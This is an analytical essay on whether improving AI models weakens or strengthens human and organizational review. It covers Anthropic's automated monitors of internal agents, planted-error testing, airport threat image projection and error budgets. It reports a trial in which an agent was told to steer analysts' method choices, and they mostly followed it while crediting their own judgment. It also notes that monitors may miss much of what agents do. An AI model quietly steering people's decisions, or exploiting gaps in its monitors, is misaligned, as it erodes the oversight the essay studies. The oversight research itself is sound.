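For individual commands, the change is best described as a transfer of vigilance from users to another model, a classifier. Many users had been paying little attention to permission prompts, and the classifier probably stops more dangerous commands than they did. Anthropic hasn't shown that the classifier does better than a careful expert. In code review, people kept up their effort but spread it over more code, and AI reviewers took over much of the remaining review. Neither case shows that safer models made people less vigilant, because fatigue and a growing workload could have had the same effect.

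Vigilance may also be changing form as people stop checking commands and concentrate on plans and results. That would be a good use of their time if they judged the plans and results independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts had to recommend whether to expand or end a fictional advice program for farms. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two reasonable answers, and the researchers told the agent to favor one, chosen at random.

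The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered a final survey thought their recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent, since both options were reasonable and the agent had to give honest arguments. The agent also had less influence on their final recommendations, which depended more on the numerical results. But the trial suggests that people who stop approving commands to focus on bigger decisions may still leave many of those decisions to the agent.

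At a large enough scale, people cannot approve every action anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how well people and software oversee the company's agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that the company's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending five seconds checking each decision would take about 8,700 full-time employees.

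Instead, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterward and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. The low blocking rate may mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses much of what they do. Human reviewers can't tell which is true by looking only at the cases the automated systems send them.

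## When model quality and organizational checks strengthen each other

If the software that picks cases for Anthropic's human reviewers picked better ones, the reviewers would find more problems per hour. Better AI would then make human checking more valuable, so the two would be complements.

In the review budget worked out earlier they were substitutes, because only the model's error rate changed. The damage that review prevents in an average case is

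value of review = p × c × L

where p is the model's error rate, c is the catch rate and L is the damage each escaped error does. If p falls and nothing else changes, review loses value in proportion. It gains value only if c × L rises by a larger factor than p falls, or if review brings some benefit that the formula leaves out. This could happen in four ways: the model gets riskier work, it signals its doubts well, its errors teach people how to improve the next version, or its remaining errors are ones that people catch easily.

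Two safeguards can do better together than either does alone and still be substitutes, meaning that each lowers the value of adding the other. Suppose two reviewers each catch 50 of 100 errors, independently of each other. Together they catch 75, so the second reviewer adds only 25 once the first is there.

### Riskier work

In the office from the first example, the new model makes a quarter as many errors. If reviewers still catch the same share of them, review is worth more than before only if the damage per error rises from $300 to over $1,200. Moving the model to disability claims, where each error does $3,000 of damage, would raise the damage that review prevents from $90,000 to $225,000 a month.

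This depends on whether reviewers can judge the harder claims. If they catch only 20% of the errors, review prevents $60,000 of damage, less than before the upgrade. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating tasks of varying complexity. In complex tasks, combining people and machines gave the best economic result only if each improved the other's work, and this remained true when machines became cheaper and better. Without that mutual improvement, the combination could do worse than people or machines alone, because it added too little performance to justify its extra cost.

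Harm can also increase even when checking becomes more valuable. At a catch rate of 75%, the 25 escaped errors on disability claims cause $75,000 of damage a month, while the 100 escaped errors on the old work caused $30,000. A fair comparison would include the errors people made on disability claims before the model took over. The office also may not pay for the extra checking that the new work justifies, especially if claimants bear most of the loss.

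### Signals that point reviewers to errors

A model that reports its uncertainty well can help reviewers catch more errors per hour, even if it makes fewer errors than the model it replaces. Suppose the old model's 400 errors are spread evenly over 10,000 cases, while 80 of the new model's 100 errors are in the 1,000 cases it marks as least certain. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the cases they check, they would catch about 30 errors by checking 1,000 of the old model's cases and 60 by checking the new model's 1,000 least certain cases.

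| Errors reviewers catch | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 1,000 cases they check | 30 | 60 |
| In the other 9,000 cases | 270 | 15 |

An office that can check only 1,000 cases finds twice as many errors after the upgrade. An office that used to check everything finds far fewer errors in the last 9,000 checks than it did before, so it has good reason to drop most of them. When the model's signals are good, accuracy and checking are therefore complements for a small review team and substitutes for a large one. In this example, the small team gains only if more than 4% of the marked cases contain errors, because 4% was the old model's average error rate.

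Sweden's breast-screening trial used risk scores in this way to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Most experiments instead show people the AI's confidence or its reasons and let them decide every case.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

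| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, letting people make the final decision usually lost some of its advantage. This is consistent with human judgment losing value as AI improves. But the last two rows come from different tasks, so they don't show what happens when a better AI takes over the same task.

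Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers on that task.

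Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference, so the results give little support to the idea that such signals are enough. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive (g = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). This time, dividing the labor was associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. However, only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included the AI working alone. AI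 agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

### Learning from errors

If reviewers' corrections reach the developer, one correction can prevent many later errors. Suppose a correction leads to a fix for a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The fix prevents one error a month in an office that handles 10,000 cases a month and ten in an office that handles 100,000. If a better model is used for more cases, each correction therefore prevents more errors. But reviewers also have fewer errors to correct. The office's reviewers now find 75 a month instead of 300, so each correction has to prevent more than four times as many later errors for the total prevented to rise.

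In a small example of such learning, attacks that Apollo Research shared with Anthropic helped it improve Claude Code's classifier. But Apollo was deliberately looking for failures, which an insurer's reviewers don't do. Companies may also keep their failures private. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, notes that outsiders usually can't see incident databases because companies worry about liability and intellectual property.

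Reviewers can learn as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants saw about 30 cases in one session and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants were told.

Participants working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when they received both explanations from the AI and feedback (the right answers afterward) (g = 0.30, though the plausible range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Explanations, which are a feature of the model, and feedback, which an organization provides, therefore each seem to help more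 when the other is present. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the pattern may have another cause. An office would also struggle to provide such feedback if it learned of a wrong decision only when a customer appealed months later.

### When people and the model fail on the same cases

The protection that review gives depends on how often reviewers fail when the model has failed:

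chance of an escaped error = chance the model errs × chance reviewers miss it, given that the model erred

If a model errs in 2% of cases and reviewers miss 10% of its errors, 0.2% of cases go wrong. If reviewers miss half of the errors, because people and the model find the same cases difficult, 1% go wrong. An office that measured a 10% miss rate by testing its reviewers on typical mistakes would expect 0.2% in both situations.

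Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the same reasoning to defend imperfect AI as a second check in laboratories. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI independently notices 70%, only 6% go unnoticed by both. If their misses are not independent, that share could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 11.5%. Radpour argues that AI errors are largely unrelated to human lapses such as fatigue, but considers correlated errors the most dangerous case, as when people accept wrong AI output without question. The paper has no new data on how strong the correlation is.

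An upgrade could make review more valuable if the remaining errors were easier for reviewers to catch. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, so review catches errors in 1% of cases. A new model errs in only 1.5% of cases, and reviewers catch 90% of its errors because they are easy to see. Review now catches errors in 1.35% of cases, and uncaught errors fall from 1% to 0.15%. But an upgrade is at least as likely to leave errors that are harder to catch, because developers can most easily remove the mistakes that people notice and report. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers were worse at spotting the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than the ones it blocked.

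### The competence shadow

Seeing a model's answer first can also lead people to share its blind spots. Siddique calls this the competence shadow. For example, an AI's list of hazards for an elder-care robot might cover mechanical failures and collisions but not how someone with dementia might react to a warning. An engineer who starts from that list may check every item and never think of the missing one.

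In Siddique's theory, four effects multiply. The AI's list of hazards narrows what engineers consider to 80% of the full range of problems. Checking the list takes 70% of their effort, which leaves 30% for finding anything new. Because they doubt themselves, they keep only 70% of the hazards they find that the AI didn't mention. Managers, impressed by how fast the AI works, cut the time for the analysis by 40%. Together, these effects leave 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.1, of the engineers' normal ability to find hazards the AI missed. An engineer who would normally find 85% of hazards then finds only about 9% of those.

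The first column of results below uses Siddique's figures. The second applies the same formulas to a better AI.

| Arrangement | Hazards found if the AI alone finds 65% | If the AI alone finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% | 91% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% | 84% |
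| Engineer goes first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% | 92% |
| One engineer without AI | 85% | 85% |

With the weaker AI, having an engineer review its draft is much worse than using no AI. But Siddique chose the effect sizes as plausible illustrations and did not measure them. The comparison is also uneven, partly because the second arrangement uses three engineers. With one, it would find 84% of hazards, slightly fewer than an engineer working alone. Its formula also assumes that everyone misses the same 12% of hazards, so a better AI hardly helps, while the formula for the last AI arrangement makes no such assumption.

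In Siddique's formulas, a good workflow and a good AI are partly substitutes, and the workflow matters most while the AI is still mediocre. As the AI improves, the gap between reviewing the AI's draft and letting the engineer go first shrinks from 22 percentage points to about one. By the paper's own condition, reviewing a draft becomes better than working without AI once the AI finds about 84% of hazards (the paper gives 74%, which doesn't match its formula). The formulas therefore don't support Siddique's conclusion that whether the tool helps or harms depends entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is.

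Some evidence supports the general concern. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Clinicians and AI working together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

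### A falling catch rate without complacency

An upgrade can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even if they work exactly as before. Suppose an old model makes 400 easy errors and 100 hard ones each month, and reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. If a new model makes 50 easy errors and 100 hard ones, the share caught falls from 76% to about 43%.

| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Overall catch rate | Escaped errors |
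|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 360 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 76% | 120 |
| New model | 45 of 50 | 20 of 100 | 43% | 85 |

The overall catch rate fell from 76% to 43% even though nobody relaxed. A manager who expected it to stay at 76% would have predicted 36 escaped errors, a reduction of 84. The actual reduction was 35, so the manager would calculate an offset of 58% and blame the reviewers. The true offset is zero, because their behavior didn't change.

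To tell the two explanations apart, the office has to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of error. If reviewers still catch 90% of the easy errors, complacency is not the cause. Reliably distinguishing 90% from 80% requires about 200 easy errors in each period. The new model makes only 50 a month, so the office needs about four months of data after an upgrade.

The example also shows why an office should care which errors an upgrade removes. Eliminating 350 easy errors prevented just 35 from escaping, since reviewers would have caught the rest. If the new model had instead made 400 easy errors and 20 hard ones, escaped errors would have fallen from 120 to 56. Customers would have been better off with that model, even though it would have looked much worse in a benchmark, with 420 errors instead of 150.

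### How Euro NCAP balances assistance and engagement

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has built the idea of complements into a scoring rule. Its grading of assisted driving began in 2020, according to RoadSafe's *Euro NCAP releases Assisted Highway Driving Gradings*. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), in its July version, gives a car up to 100 points for vehicle assistance, such as how well it steers and controls its speed. It gives up to 100 more for driver engagement, which covers honest marketing, clear displays, driver monitoring and how easily the driver can steer against the system. Only the lower score counts:

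assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60 overall. Improving its steering enough to earn 95 for assistance would add nothing, while raising engagement to 70 would add ten points. A manufacturer therefore has to keep drivers engaged to get credit for advanced automation.

The rules for engagement also address some ways that drivers evade monitoring. A car gets no points for detecting hands on the wheel if it relies only on steering force. Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned to trigger this kind of sensor with a nudge. A car can earn four bonus points if it switches off assistance for the rest of the trip after about three distractions in half an hour, though its total for detecting distraction is capped at 20. It must also score at least half the points for both monitoring and ease of steering to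 earn any driver-monitoring points in Euro NCAP's separate star rating.

The overall grade is less strict because strong safety backup can make up for weak engagement. Euro NCAP adds assistance competence to a score out of 100 for safety backup, which includes emergency braking and stopping the car if the driver becomes unresponsive. A total of 160 earns "Very Good", 140 "Good", 120 "Moderate" and 100 "Entry". Under an earlier version of the protocol, a Tesla Model S scored 30% for competence and 94% for backup, and was graded "Moderate", according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). A Porsche Macan scored 85% and 92% and was graded "Very Good". The Tesla lost points partly for the name "Autopilot" and for resisting the driver's steering.

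The rule reflects a judgment about how cars should work, and the grades don't show that cars with balanced scores crash less. IIHS found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so a car that scores high on both assistance and engagement may be no safer than one with good emergency braking alone.

### Conditions that favor substitutes or complements

| Condition | Favors substitutes | Favors complements | Evidence |
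|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The model does the same work with fewer errors | Damage per error rises by a larger factor than errors fall, and reviewers can judge the new work | Arithmetic and Zanardelli's simulation |
| Signals | Errors are spread evenly, or the team already checks everything | Errors are concentrated in cases the model marks, and the team can check only some cases | Confidence displays made no significant difference; dividing the work looks more promising |
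| Learning | Errors become too rare to learn from, or reports never reach the developer | Each lesson improves many later cases, or reviewers learn when to trust the model | Correlations in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis |
| Joint failure | The remaining errors are ones people also miss | The remaining errors are ones people catch easily | Little direct measurement; the competence shadow is mostly theory |
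| Relative skill | The AI is better than the reviewer at the same judgment | The reviewer is better, or does a different part of the task | Two meta-analyses, though they compare different tasks |

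## What keeps human and organizational checking in place

Even when review is still worthwhile, it can decline through inattention, weak incentives, budget cuts, drift or wider use. Organizations can protect it in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

| Measure | Main route it blocks | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Attention, incentives | Making realistic errors and handling them | Good evidence that it measures detection, less that it improves it |
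| Time reviews and recheck accepted work | Drift | Skilled people's time | Statistical reasoning and audits of airport security |
| Set minimum staffing and workload limits | Budgets, wider use | Idle reviewers or slower work | Evidence that rushed review is worse, but little for any exact limit |
| Review again after a change | Wider use, drift | Delay and extra checking | Mainly a rationale |
| Set an error budget (a limit on failures that controls the pace of change) | Budgets, wider use | Slower change after failures | Established practice, but mainly a rationale for AI review |
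| Practice without the AI | Drift, through lost skill | Slower work | Mainly a rationale |

### Planted threats in airport X-rays

For at least two decades, airports have used threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

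TIP makes threats more frequent and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also gives them a reason to stay alert, because managers see their scores. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Threat image projection (TIP) scores reflect real ability. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. When a screener's TIP score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. But the scores overstated how often screeners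 found real items. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, while their average TIP score was higher and rose to around 90% over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had started to recognize the pictures.

Some screeners say they spot planted threats because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images with planted threats. In about one in six images, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without these images the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple bags distorted the scores more. Excluding them lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points, and a real attacker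 would presumably choose a cluttered bag.

Neither study compared screeners who worked with TIP to those who worked without it, so they support TIP more as a measurement than as a cure for inattention. The planted threats appeared in only about 3% of images at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, and Wolfe's experiments suggest that screeners still miss many threats when they are this rare. TIP may also create a new source of error, because a screener who is told that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues advise airports not to replace covert tests with TIP.

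A program of planted errors can also lapse. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, states that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in fiscal year 2013. Some of them had no commercial flights for all or part of the year, but TSA could not say how many. At other airports, TSA had installed new X-ray machines incompatible with the TIP software, so it had switched TIP off for an extended period. TSA also had no process to check whether every airport had sent its data. A company that upgrades its AI model could lose its planted errors in the same way, at the time it most needs to know whether reviewers are becoming less vigilant.

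### Planting errors in AI output

Anthropic used the same technique when it replaced one permission prompt per tester with a dangerous command. It measured vigilance once and did not try to raise it. Sentinel tasks are meant to raise vigilance, but Yin and colleagues tried them only on simulated reviewers.

Suppose the office that handles 10,000 cases a month plants 200 errors. At six minutes per file, reviewing them takes 20 hours, and somebody must also create them and make sure none takes effect. If reviewers catch 75%, the office knows its overall catch rate to within about six percentage points. But if 20 reviewers share the planted errors equally, each sees ten a month, and the margin of error on one person's catch rate is about 27 points. A manager who rewarded or punished people on one month's results would therefore mostly be responding to luck.

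Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats it takes to compare screeners fairly. Their measure was reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

| Reliability | Suitable use | Threats needed per screener, first half-year | Threats needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 | 324 |
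| 0.9 | Ideal for decisions about individuals | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because screeners were finding nearly all the planted threats, so good and average performers scored nearly the same. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. An office would need to do the same, especially after an upgrade that removes the model's most obvious mistakes.

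A catch rate doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every file would catch every planted error, so the office should also count how many correct files each reviewer rejects.

### Measuring how carefully people check

Review time is the easiest measure of vigilance to collect because software can record it automatically. But a reviewer can inflate it by leaving a file open without reading it, and time per file may fall for a good reason, such as a clearer display. Still, if it halves in the month after an upgrade, a manager has an early reason to look more closely.

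The office can then choose between planting errors and auditing accepted work, which means having someone recheck a random sample of approved files. Suppose the catch rate falls from 75% to 40%, so that escaped errors rise from 25 to 60 per 10,000 cases. By the usual statistical standards, the office would need about 30 planted errors in each period to detect the fall. With an audit, it would need to recheck about 5,400 files in each period because so few contain an error. At six minutes per file, that would take 540 hours, more than half the time the office spends on review in a month.

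Audits are still necessary because they find the model's real mistakes, whereas planted errors show only whether people catch the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. The office could save time by auditing mainly the cases where the model was least certain, but it would learn little about the mistakes the model makes when it is confident.

Testers should be independent of the people they test. TSA's local staff used to run covert tests in which volunteers carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding anonymous volunteers for the local tests. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after TSA discussed the results with airport managers and extended the contractor's work by six months. The narrower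 gap made the local results more believable, but it doesn't necessarily mean that screeners had become more vigilant.

Measurement is useful only if somebody acts on the results. In a later report, also titled *Aviation Security*, GAO found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses from covert tests to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases, officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on the problem.

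### Staffing and workload limits

Some rules protect reviewers' attention by limiting how long they work without a break. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. The limit fits Bainbridge's claim that attention fades within half an hour, but the evidence for the exact number is weak. In an hour-long simulated screening task, performance did not decline with or without breaks, though breaks made the work less distressing.

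Other rules limit how much work each reviewer receives. In Naito's theory, the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available hours. With 1,000 review hours a month and six minutes per case, the office can accept 10,000 cases. Before giving a better model 20,000 cases, it would have to double its review hours or show that three minutes per case is enough. This prevents wider use of the model from quietly reducing the attention each case gets.

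Limiting the number of cases is crude because a patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less work than one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. Naito therefore proposes weighting each submission by features that a clerk or a program can count, so that nobody has to judge its content first. The finding that patent examiners search less when they have less time supports limiting the workload, but Naito presents the weights as an untested proposal. In Naito's simulations, which used assumed growth rates, limiting and pricing the flow of work delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.

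Minimum staffing rules protect the review team from budget cuts, but after an upgrade the full team may cost more than the damage it prevents. A legal minimum is therefore easiest to justify when errors are serious and the firm doesn't bear the losses. A minimum can still allow large savings, as in Sweden's breast-screening trial, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### A fresh review after a change

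An organization can also end reduced checking whenever the developer updates the model or managers give it a new task. Reviewers then return to full checking until they have enough evidence of how the model performs after the change. For example, a good record on routine renewals would not justify light checks when the model starts handling disability claims.

Suppose a developer says its new model errs in 1% of cases, down from 4%. If an office fully checks 300 of its own cases, it should find about three errors if the claim holds there and about 12 if the rate is still 4%. At six minutes per case, the test takes 30 hours. It won't reveal errors that reviewers can't recognize or that occur once in 10,000 cases, so a model with access to bank accounts may need a different kind of test.

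It is hard to decide what counts as a change. A new version number is obvious, but developers sometimes adjust models without announcing it, and a task can expand by a few cases a week. Barrett and colleagues advise defining such events in advance, which would help, but they did not test this. A review can also miss the danger it is meant to find, as happened in Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview.

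### Error budgets

Software companies use error budgets to take more risk deliberately while keeping it within a limit. In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, a team sets a target such as 99.9% availability. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, about 40 minutes of downtime in four weeks. New features can cause outages, so a team with budget left can release them faster. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says a team would ideally spend the whole budget on the risks of launching features.

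Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a team that has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks to stop all changes and releases, except fixes for urgent or security problems, until the service meets its target again. The policy describes this as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment.

An error budget is risk compensation that an organization chooses and limits in advance. By setting the limit, the organization openly decides how to divide the benefit of a better model between safety and savings. Suppose the insurance office allows 100 escaped errors a month, the number it had with the old model. After the upgrade, unchanged review would let only 25 escape, so the office could allow 75 more by checking more lightly or handling more cases. Using the whole allowance would be an offset of 100%. If the office lowered the limit to 50, the offset could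 be at most 33%, and customers would keep most of the safety gain.

The comparison with online services has limits. An outage is usually obvious within minutes, but a wrongly rejected claim may stay hidden, so the office would need planted errors and audits to know how much of its error budget it had used. A missed diagnosis can also harm a patient permanently, whereas an outage ends. Counting all errors equally would allow too much risk in serious cases, so those need a separate, much lower limit.

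Managers can also ignore the limit. Google (2018) acknowledges that a company may keep releasing software that is consistently over its error budget, because delay would do more harm than the inconvenience to users. It also calls a complete freeze "a drastic step" and suggests alternatives, such as raising the share of staff time spent on reliability from 5% to 50%, or paying for spare capacity. These options make the policy easier to accept but weaken its guarantee. Google's guidance explains why error budgets should work and how to run them, but it doesn't compare outages at companies with and without them.

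### Practice without the AI

Limits and measurements can keep people checking, but they don't preserve the skill of recognizing a mistake. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that reviewers lose this skill when an AI does the work that used to give them practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI may stop noticing when a clause is missing. The article recommends regular, structured practice without the AI, like the manual flying required of pilots.

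One day a month of practice without the AI would take about 5% of a full-time reviewer's hours. An office could avoid extra mistakes by using old cases with known outcomes, which would also show how well each person performs alone. Extra mistakes are harder to avoid in medicine, where practice on real patients might mean giving them worse care than they would get with the AI's help.

The article gives a reason for such practice but no trial results, and the colonoscopy studies did not clearly show that doctors lost skill. Practice should matter more over several years, or for new employees who never learned to do the work themselves.

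Practice also has less value once a model is much better than its reviewers. According to the article, experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65% of the questions on a difficult science test, while the leading model in 2026 correctly answers about 94%. Practice that kept reviewers at 65% would not make them good judges of most of the model's answers. They may still notice problems the test doesn't cover, such as a missing document or a request the model misunderstood.

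### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, be able to monitor them and to detect and deal with anomalies. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

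Nobody can yet measure the requirement's effect, but research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that it works. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, so making people aware of it may do little by itself. Naito points out that the law also presumes that reviewers are able to scrutinize what they approve. Article 14 sets no general minimum for review time or for the share of errors reviewers catch, so an office could warn reviewers about automation bias and give them a button to reject the AI's decision, but still assign them more files than they can read.

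The World Economic Forum's article proposes requiring organizations to show that reviewers can override the system, not just that a reviewer is present. Planted errors could provide that evidence. European data protection law already contains a related principle for automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the Forum's article, regulators do not accept a token human review and expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

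### When to remove a human check

All these measures make sense only if human review is worth preserving. If a review team costs $50,000 a month and catches only 5 of a model's 100 monthly errors, each error caught costs $10,000. Training and planted errors might help reviewers catch somewhat more, but an automated check might catch far more for less money. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. In such a case, keeping the human check instead would leave the people it is supposed to protect less safe.

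A weak check can also do harm beyond the resources it uses. Other teams may take less care because they believe someone has already reviewed the work, much as each group in northern Iraq relied on precautions the others were not taking. The reviewer may also take the blame for mistakes they had no realistic chance of catching. Naito cites the researcher Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

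Naito replies that an automated check can make mistakes too, so somebody must verify it. If a person remains accountable for a decision but relies on an untested checker, they are certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

This is a good argument against trusting an untested checker, but it doesn't show that people must read every case. Verifying a checker takes much less work than doing its job. An office can test software on thousands of planted errors overnight, without fatigue affecting the results. People can then concentrate on auditing a sample of real decisions, looking especially for mistakes that the model and the checker both miss because they have similar weaknesses. They would need to repeat this whenever either system changed.

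The case for removing human review is strongest when an office has tested its reviewers and the automated check on the same errors, found that the reviewers add little, and kept enough skilled staff to audit the results. A low catch rate alone does not justify removing reviewers, because they may be missing errors only for lack of time. If they have 30 seconds per file, giving them longer could be better than replacing them.
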